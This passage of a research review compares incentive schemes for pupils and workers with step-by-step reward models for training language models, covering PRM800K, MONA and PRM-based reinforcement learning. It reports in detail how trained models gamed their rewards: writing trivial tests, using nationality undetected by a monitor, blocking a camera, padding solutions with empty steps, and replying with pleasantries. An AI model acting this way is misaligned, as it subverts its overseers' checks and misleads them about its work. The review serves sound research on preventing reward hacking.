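Fryer's most persuasive explanation is that pupils did not know how to produce the result, whereas a child in Dallas only had to know how to read a book. Researchers in New York followed twelve pupils and observed ten classrooms, and found that the pupils were keen on the money. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when asked how they could earn more next time, the pupils talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

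Other explanations also fit the results. Pupils may find it hard to work now for money that comes weeks later, whereas a book quiz gives feedback at once. Good scores may require good teaching, which a pupil cannot supply. Test scores may also depend so much on luck that extra work seems unlikely to be rewarded. Fryer ranks the three paid measures from least to most noisy as books, grades and tests, and the effects of the programmes decrease in the same order, though three programmes provide only weak evidence of a pattern.

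Each of these explanations holds only if someone else knows which inputs matter. Where the Dallas scheme worked, it did so because reading books helps children read better. An employer who is as unsure as the worker how to get the result doesn't know which inputs to reward, and may end up paying for whatever is easy to count.

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, compared two kinds of contract for maternity care providers in India. One paid for inputs, the care providers gave, and the other for outputs, the health of their patients. Both reduced heavy bleeding after childbirth by similar amounts, but the output contracts paid out four times as much. In principle, paying for outputs leaves skilled providers free to find better methods than an input contract would prescribe, but the evidence that better-qualified providers did so was only suggestive.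 The result favours input payments on cost, in a field where much of what a provider should do is already known.

### Did anyone look for gaming?

Unchanged test scores show that a scheme failed, but not whether pupils gamed it. In Dallas, pupils took each quiz on a library computer and had one chance to pass, which made cheating harder. Fryer did not measure how often pupils tried to cheat. He also did not know how many books pupils read in the schools without payments, so he could not tell how much extra reading the payments produced. Mohanan and colleagues checked inputs and outputs themselves, which guards against false claims but not against neglect of whatever the contract left out.

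*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) came closer to testing the multitask model. In Houston, fifth graders and their parents each earned $2 for every maths objective the child mastered in a practice program, and teachers could earn bonuses too. Pupils mastered 1.09 standard deviations more objectives than those in the comparison schools, but their scores on the state maths test rose by only 0.076 standard deviations. Scores fell in science and social studies, which carried no payments. Reading scores fell by 0.039 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance.

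The averages hide a sharp split:

| Pupils' earlier maths scores | Extra objectives mastered | Change in maths scores | Change in unrewarded subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1.75 | +0.18 | No loss in reading |
| Lower | 0.70 | None | −0.11 |

The weaker pupils did more of what the scheme paid for, but the tests detected no gain in maths, and they fell behind elsewhere. Two years after the payments ended, their reading scores were still 0.133 lower, although the standard error of 0.069 leaves this uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when one task is paid and others compete for the same attention, so it could have arisen without any cheating. However, Fryer and colleagues noticed the pattern only after the experiment and had not planned to test for it.

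The same article describes the Washington programme, which paid middle-school pupils on five measures, including attendance, behaviour and short tests. Pupils committed 28% fewer behavioural offences, and scores rose by 0.15 in reading and 0.14 in maths per year. Washington may have avoided Houston's losses because its broader set of payments left fewer useful activities unpaid. The gains for the second year and for both years together fall just short of statistical significance once the analysis accounts for similarities among pupils in the same school.

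Incentives do not always distort effort. In *In-kind incentives and health worker performance*, Bernal and Martinez (2020) randomly offered non-cash rewards to 38 of 75 community health teams in El Salvador. All 75 teams received monitoring and feedback. After a year, the teams offered rewards did better on outreach and on the quality and timeliness of care. Bernal and Martinez checked whether teams had changed how they reported their work or shifted effort away from unrewarded outcomes, and found neither.

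### Teaching people to value effort

According to Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness (1992), effort normally feels unpleasant, but it becomes less so when rewards repeatedly follow it. A person or animal rewarded for hard work on one task should then work harder on another.

In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay and colleagues (2022) tested whether paying people for effort leads them to seek out demanding work. In a laboratory experiment with 121 people, they based payment during a memory task on cardiovascular signs of how hard each person was working. People who had earned money for effort then chose harder problems in a maths task that paid nothing for performance. Online experiments with larger samples supported the effect. Cardiovascular signs are harder to fake than a count of hours or pages, but the experiments did not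 test whether people tried to fool the measure.

Praise can also serve as a reward. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) praised fifth graders for either their intelligence or their hard work after an easy set of puzzles, then gave them a set on which they did badly. The children praised for effort persisted longer and did better on a final set. When the children reported their scores to pupils at another school, nearly 40% of those praised for intelligence exaggerated, compared with about 13% of those praised for effort. Li and Bates (2019) ran close replications with more than 600 children in China and found little sign that praise for intelligence harmed performance, so the effect on persistence and results is in doubt. The original experiment also gave children little opportunity to fake effort to earn praise, which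 is different from exaggerating a score.

### From workers to models

Fatigue limits how far people will exploit a payment. Suppose a worker earns an amount a for each unit of visible activity, and the fatigue from v units is as bad for the worker as losing v²/2 in pay. The worker's net gain, av − v²/2, is greatest at v = a, so the worker stops there. A model doesn't tire, so unless its reward includes a penalty for activity, a reward for each tool call keeps favouring more calls up to the limit.

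The worker with a fixed day also has to give up useful work to look busy, but a model that finishes well within its limit can pad the attempt without giving up anything useful. When the limit is tight, padding competes with useful work, as in the multitask model.

Holmstrom's argument for using informative signals partly applies to training models, though for a different reason. There is no need to compensate a model for risk, but luck in the outcome still makes training noisier, and a good signal about the steps can reduce that noise. The fixed wage suits training poorly, because a contractor on a fixed price still does some work, whereas under GRPO a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every attempt.

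Like the pupils, models can lack a method for producing a result, and rewarding useful intermediate steps may help them for the same reason. But a model in training makes many attempts at each task, while a child in Dallas had one chance at each quiz. Training can turn a loophole that one attempt finds by accident into a habit. An input measure that resisted gaming for a year in a school would therefore face a much harder test in training.

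## Feedback on each step and the case that it resists gaming

Like the payments for books in Dallas, step rewards depend on someone knowing which inputs matter. Here, a judge has to know whether each step of every attempt matters. Most of the early research used mathematics, where a reader can check a solution line by line. Researchers collected judgments of individual steps and used them to train a process reward model (PRM), which could score far more solutions than people could read.

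### How people and programs label steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed raters a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. Every step before the marked one was labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect".

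In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers mark solution steps as positive, neutral or negative. A correct and reasonable step was positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it didn't. Any other step was negative. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

One of their problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. The table labels a faulty solution in three ways. The solution and the counts in the last column are illustrative.

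| Step | Human label | Outcome label | Continuations that reach 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x. | Correct | Incorrect | 13 of 16 |
| 2. The denominator is 3x − 7. | Correct | Incorrect | 13 of 16 |
| 3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | Correct | Incorrect | 14 of 16 |
| 4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | Correct | Incorrect | 15 of 16 |
| 5. So 5x = 6x − 7. | Incorrect | Incorrect | 1 of 16 |
| 6. So x = 7. | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 of 16 |

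The mistake is in step 5, where the last term should be 14. Step 6 follows from step 5 but contains the same mistake, so it is also incorrect under Uesato's rule. Lightman's labellers would have left it unlabelled. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that apply the verdict on the final answer to every step, including the four correct ones.

The last column shows how to label steps without human readers. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and a program calculates the share of completions that reach the right answer. That share estimates the chance of success from that point, and its change from one step to the next can serve as a progress reward. Developers can use the share itself as the label or convert it to a yes or no. This method uses computing time instead of paid labor, but it measures how often the right answer follows a step, not whether the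 step is sound. A wrong step that the model usually corrects later gets a high label, and a sound step on a very hard problem gets a low one.

A PRM is usually a language model with one extra job, which is to predict the label after each step. With two labels, training minimises

loss = −Σ over steps t of [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Here yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and pₜ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct. Step 5 is incorrect, so it adds 2.30 to the loss if the PRM gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1.

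To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is right. A solution with six steps at 0.98 each scores 0.89, and changing one step to 0.10 lowers the score to 0.09. Twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67, so this method tends to favor shorter solutions.

A correct step isn't necessarily useful. In a small first phase of the labelling, labellers chose each next step from several candidates, and if none was positive, the solution continued from a neutral one. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. Yet the scoring rule that worked best for ranking solutions counted neutral steps as positive. That did little harm when the solver wasn't trained on the scores, but if they became a training reward, the rule would leave room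 for the solver to pad its solutions with neutral steps.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share with at least one wrong step among solutions with a right answer. Two raters judged reasoning error on 200 solutions per model. For each problem, the solver generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

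| What the solver learned to imitate | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9 to 31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8 to 18.0) |
| Its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1 to 22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6 to 8.3) |
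| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5 to 6.5) |
| Its own solutions that an ORM ranked first | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6 to 8.4) |
| Human-written solutions, then its own that an ORM ranked first | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0 to 6.8) |
| Human-written solutions, then its own steps that a PRM ranked first | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5 to 7.1) |

(The lower figure in brackets counts only errors that both raters saw, and the higher one counts errors that either saw.)

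Outcome feedback alone was nearly as good at producing right answers and needed much less human input, a few tokens per problem rather than hundreds for a written solution. But with majority voting, about a fifth of its right answers came with a wrong step. In a problem about how many masks a man uses in two days, one solution reached the correct total of 12 using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters' ranges overlap a good deal, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

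The ORM rows are more surprising. The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet its ratings of single steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

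In the last row, the PRM did influence the solver's training. At each step the solver proposed 96 continuations, the PRM picked one, and the solver learned to imitate the result. The PRM gave no measurable advantage over the ORM, and nothing suggests that the solver learned to fool it. However, the solver was only lightly optimized against the PRM, for at most five rounds. The researchers also kept the round with the lowest final-answer error, so any later decline would not appear in the table.

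### Choosing among solutions with PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues had far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution. To join the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 trial questions.

The researchers mostly sent labelers "convincing" wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but were rated highly by the current PRM. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so labels on these solutions were more useful for training it. In a smaller experiment, labeling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling solutions chosen at random.

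The test used best-of-N selection. A fixed solver built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM scored every solution, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. That answer was right for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

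The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not clean. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The trend in these results may also explain why Uesato's team found a near tie in final-answer errors, since a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

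The solver never learned from the PRM's scores, because the PRM only chose among solutions the solver had already written. The experiment therefore shows that a PRM can find good solutions in a large set, which is easier than staying accurate while a solver learns from its scores. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), blurs this distinction by opening with the claim that OpenAI had trained a model by rewarding each correct step of reasoning, although the step labels had trained only the PRM.

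### The argument from safety

Researchers also wanted step feedback for a reason that had little to do with scores on mathematics tests, which Stuhlmüller and Byun set out in a 2022 post for Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant. They argue that nobody can write down a long-term goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would object to if they understood it, so developers train on proxies instead. A capable enough system will raise its score on a proxy in whatever way is easiest, which may be to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution rather than do the work.

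Their alternative is to divide a task into steps that people understand and to judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. For example, a system that reviews medical studies might check whether each study is relevant, was a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias before combining the results. If training uses no final score, the system cannot game one. OpenAI made a similar claim for mathematics, where feedback on each step directly rewards a chain of reasoning that people endorse.

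Uesato and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an assistant that deals repeatedly with the same users. If training rewards the users' total satisfaction, the assistant gains by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If training instead rewards each action only by its own rating, the assistant may still change what people want, but the action that does so earns nothing extra. Developers could also keep the outcome score and penalise manipulation, but that works only for manipulation they can detect.

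All of this assumes that the judge can tell good steps from bad ones, which was hard even in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labels because raters were inconsistent or problems were ambiguous. In the solutions that their PRM picked, at least one of the two raters found a wrong step thirteen times as often as both did. Judging steps is harder in other fields. For example, a program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished chip layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Step feedback may also be most useful in those fields, because a bad step is more likely to improve the measured outcome there. Manipulating a user can raise reported satisfaction, whereas bad algebra rarely produces the right number.

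The argument also assumes that the steps a judge sees are the ones that lead to the result. As Uesato and colleagues point out, a language model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produces its answer, so a judge may approve reasoning that had little influence on the result. Penalising a model's written reasoning can also lead it to hide its intent. The argument for step feedback is stronger when the steps are actions with visible effects, such as running a command or editing a file, than when they are explanations.

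A separate objection is that the step-by-step approach may sacrifice performance. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on one metric can almost always beat the step-by-step approach on that metric, and they expect strong pressure to train systems that way. A reader of the Ought post added that limited human supervision might achieve more if people used it to specify the outcome better. OpenAI's mathematics results are in effect a reply, because the safer method also scored higher. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, where an alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for safety, and said that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The result also doesn't show what the tax would be in reinforcement learning, because the solver wasn't trained on either kind of feedback.

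### Stopping rewards from flowing backwards

If later ratings count towards earlier actions, the assistant in Uesato's example has a reason to manipulate its users. Step rewards alone don't stop later ratings from counting, because ordinary reinforcement learning, including the version of GRPO that uses step rewards, credits each action with every later reward. An early step therefore still earns more reward if it makes later steps easier to pass.

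Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method that does meet the condition. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains action i to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the end of the attempt)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. MONA trains it to maximise only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model, another language model or a team of researchers, and it must make the forecast without seeing what the action led to. In practice, the developers split each attempt into one-step attempts, add the approval to each reward and then run the usual update. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that looked useful to the overseer in advance.

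Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

Their coding environment shows the difference. A model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, and its reward for the program is the share of its own tests that pass. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the problem, and this check carries a tenth of the weight. Suppose that thorough tests lead to a program that passes 70% of them, while trivial tests lead to one that passes them all. Leaving out some small penalties and discounting, the credit for writing the tests is:

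| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training gives the model an incentive to write trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA gives trivial and thorough tests the same credit, which removes that incentive even though nobody has noticed that the tests are trivial. It doesn't give the model an incentive to write thorough tests either, unless the overseer values coverage.

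MONA has no effect on a hack that fits inside one step. When the model writes its program, it can see the tests, and it could list the expected outputs. The reward for that step would be just as high under either method. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote such programs, although a penalty for long code made them a poor choice.

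The paper also states the difference as a theorem about incentives. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action can gain by controlling any later state or reward, whereas under MONA it can gain only by controlling the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore still benefits from making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Three environments

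Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments they designed to make multi-step hacks easy to see. MONA and the method it was compared with received the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the coding environment, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. They told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA but worse results on high-quality tests that the model never saw. After about 500 updates, the ordinarily trained model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. For the same problem, the model trained with MONA wrote a program that called the sorting function.

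In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

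Ordinary training exceeded that ceiling, while MONA came close to it. The average monitor penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinarily trained model was therefore using nationality, and the monitor had missed it.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. This suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to conceal nationality. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention it before training. The flow of reward from the loan decision back to the summary was enough to produce the hack.

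The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original team's published data:

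| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA had an unusually good overseer, because the approval came from a policy that already played the game perfectly in the intended way. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked, and training with MONA stopped it from hacking. This suggests the method can remove existing hacking as well as keep an agent from discovering the hack.

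These results are evidence against the simple claim that feedback on steps resists gaming. The ordinarily trained agents also received step rewards, and they hacked in all three environments. Cutting off later rewards prevented the hacking. But two of the environments have only two steps and the third is a toy, so the results show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence of how often such hacks would arise in a long, realistic task.

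### What the overseer may look at

Feedback on each step resists gaming only if the overseer gives it without knowing the step's results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried a seemingly better-informed approval. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The hack returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that led the frozen copy to rely on nationality.

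Step labels from sampled continuations work the same way, since they rate a step by how well some model does when it continues from there. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out this kind of automatic feedback as a source of approval. This means the cheapest way to label steps gives up MONA's protection.

They rank sources of approval by how much each depends on results. The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. A less restrictive overseer asks whether the action looks useful given that the agent will carry on. Judging this is usually easier than planning, and the main experiments used this kind of approval. If the overseer simulates the rest of the task before approving, some of the hacks return. Carrying out the rest of the task in the real environment and rewarding the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

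### The price of short sight

A MONA agent will nearly always earn less measured reward than an agent trained to maximise the total. That is acceptable when the measure is faulty, as in the coding environment, where less measured reward went with better programs. But when the measure is sound, lower reward means worse performance. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance.

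In theory, the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, MONA finds an optimal policy for the original reward. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the policy does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation.

The developer also has to choose the size of a step. Larger steps, or a training horizon of several steps, usually improve performance but leave room for longer hacks. In Camera Dropbox, hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With a noisier overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. In a real task, nobody would know how many steps the shortest dangerous hack takes, so the developer would have to use a low estimate.

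MONA removes an incentive for harmful plans but does not guarantee that a model won't carry one out. Each step of such a plan might happen to look best to the overseer, or the model might pursue the plan because of goals it acquired elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose plans people could no longer follow. They do not recommend it for present systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

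### Can a learned judge take the overseer's place?

A commenter on the blog post asked whether long training would teach the agent to hack the judges with actions that look good but accomplish nothing. Shah answered that an overseer of a fairly weak agent would sometimes approve a wrong click but then see the mistake in the history and approve going back, so the agent might be inefficient but still useful. Another commenter argued that a person's approval of a single step is harder to hack than their approval of several weeks' work. Both replies are plausible for agents whose actions the overseer can follow, but neither comes with experimental evidence.

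In preliminary work, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers trained on sample games. One predicts intended behaviour, the other predicts hacking, and the approval is the difference between the two predictions. Building this overseer therefore requires someone who already knows what the hack looks like. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

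The absence of hacking is weak evidence here, because an agent that can barely play the game has little opportunity to block the camera and score twice. Heath also notes this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his settings had only one run. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hack back.

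## How models game step-by-step scores

Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose among finished solutions. A developer who trains a solver on a PRM's scores must also choose a rule for turning step scores into a reward, and solvers have exploited both the rule and the scores.

### Adding the scores up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried the simplest rule, which is to add the scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH. Their training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which resembles GRPO but takes its baseline from a second trained network instead of a group of attempts. An attempt earned

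5 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + the sum of the PRM's scores for all steps

minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Each score lies between 0 and 1. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the model's accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy was down to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, less than half of where it started.

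The model's solutions had become much longer, with many more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contain no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were single words such as "ready" and "nothing", and one was an emoji. The total reward for this attempt was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

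The PRM was partly responsible. Its labels came from sampled continuations, and a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer. This method would tend to label a heading like "Understand pattern" correct, because the heading leaves the problem as solvable as before. The PRM still gave the emptiest steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but the scores were summed, so any step that scored above zero increased the total reward. At 0.15 each, 34 such steps add more reward than a correct answer. A stricter PRM that gave them 0.05 would only have raised the number needed to 101.

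Two common remedies for padding did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues padded copies of a worked solution to a problem about baseball cards by adding lines such as "Step done.", repeating a middle step, or repeating the final answer. Penalising each step still left the padded copies with higher scores than the original. Dividing the total by the number of steps worked better against the first two kinds of padding, but it favoured copies that repeated the final answer often enough, because adding a step that scores above the average raises the average.

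### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then proposed two corrections that put a ceiling on what the steps of an attempt can earn in total. Let pₖ be the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps. The first correction, Clip, replaces the score with

min(pₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. A step that scores at or above η earns nothing, and a step below it loses the difference. No step can earn a positive reward, so extra steps can never raise the total.

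The other correction, Delta, subtracts the score of the next step:

- pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- pₖ for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step

These rewards add up to p₁, the first step's score, however many steps there are, because all the other scores cancel. (Progress rewards also rely on differences that cancel, but they subtract the previous score instead of the next one.) Similarly, the return from any step k onwards is pₖ plus the reward for the final answer, so the scores of later steps don't affect how training reinforces step k. MONA cuts off later rewards more completely because it also blocks the outcome reward.

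Delta leaves a small incentive to put off finishing. The last step's return is only the reward for the answer, while each earlier step's return also includes that step's own score. If a model writes another step instead of finishing, and that step scores 0.9, the return for that step is 0.9 higher. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because clipped scores are never above zero.

The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH after training with each reward. Each reward in the table also includes the reward for correct answers.

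| Added to the reward for correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% |
| Score from an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Sum of PRM scores | 11.2% (after one pass) |
| Sum of normalised PRM scores | 29.7% (after two passes), 12.4% (after five) |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only postponed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it but added little accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained six models with both corrections and compared them with models rewarded only for correct answers. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. The gains were somewhat larger, 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random. The corrected rewards also require training and running a PRM.

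### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs among the approaches that did not succeed. They asked why PRMs are good at picking solutions but bad at training solvers, and found that researchers combine the step scores differently in the two cases. To pick among finished solutions, researchers usually rank each one by its lowest step score or, like Lightman and colleagues, by the product of its step scores. Reinforcement learning adds the scores instead, so enough good steps can outweigh a bad one.

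Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. If step w has the lowest score in the attempt, the return from step t is

- the lowest score, p_w, if t is at or before w
- 0 if t is after w

To get this result without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score by a weight and then add the products as usual:

new score for step i = pᵢ × exp(−pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−pⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and low scores get most of the weight. T controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the lowest score, and Cheng and colleagues set it to 0.1. A solution with five steps scored 0.9 and one scored 0.15 then gets a total of 0.152, almost the same as its lowest score.

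An attempt from one of their training runs shows what goes wrong with a plain sum. The problem was to rotate a complex number, and the model wrote three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them incorrect. Their PRM, which can give negative scores, gave them to the incorrect steps. Under the sum, the three planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps had negative returns, as low as −1.24. An update based on these returns makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to write solution steps. With the reweighted scores, all nine steps had negative returns, and the first incorrect step had the most negative one.

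The planning steps lose reward here even though nothing was wrong with them. An outcome reward also penalizes good steps when the answer is wrong, so PURE loses some of the precision that makes step rewards attractive.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. This happened even when the reward also included a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

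| Training reward | AMC23 | Average of the other four tests | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| Correct answers, on all problems | 60.0% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Worst-step PRM score only | 60.0% | 45.4% | 48.3% |
| Worst-step PRM score, plus correct answers on 10% of problems | 82.5% | 46.0% | 53.3% |

(Cheng and colleagues give 49.3% as the overall average in the third row, but the five scores they list average 48.3%.)

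Training with the combined reward gave scores five points higher, on average across five tests, than rewarding correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of problems from an American school competition. The models' scores on AMC23 are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the jump from 60.0% to 82.5% is nine more problems solved. On the other four tests, the lead averages about 0.6 points. The combined reward also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other starting models, and those gains did not depend as heavily on one test. All of these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they overstate every method's performance and leave out any later decline.

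Learning speed is better evidence for the PRM. With either reward that used the PRM, the model needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the accuracy it achieved when rewarded for correct answers alone.

### What the worst-step rule did not stop

When training relied on PRM scores alone, the PRM's reward rose at about update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every such run. The model had learned to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Their PRM scores each step without seeing what comes after it, so it rewarded pleasantries for containing no mistakes even though no solution followed. Checking the final answer on 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this. Because the decline came late, a developer might also stop training earlier or reduce the weight of the PRM's scores over time.

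Another hack came from the baseline. One version of the method subtracted the average score per step once for every step in the solution, so solutions with more steps lost more than equally good ones with fewer. The code started a new step at every blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines and the PRM scored its whole solution as a single step. Subtracting the baseline per token, independently of the number of steps, fixed this.

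Checking answers did not prevent every collapse either. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward model's scores and kept the answer check on a tenth of the problems. For the first 360 updates, any highly repetitive solution was also wrong. At update 361, a few long, repetitive solutions reached the right answer, and the checker passed them. Four updates later, training had collapsed. The researchers tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving such solutions a reward of zero, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program did not catch.

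### One solution under five rules

Suppose an honest solution has five sound steps that score 0.9 each. A padded version adds 100 empty steps that score 0.15 each, a typical score for the emptiest steps in the attempt that earned 146.42. A third attempt is a single empty sentence that scores 0.99 because it contains nothing to mark wrong. The table gives the total each attempt earns from its step scores.

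| Rule | Honest solution | Padded solution | Empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 19.5 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Worst step | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Clip, with η = 0.9 | 0 | −75 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

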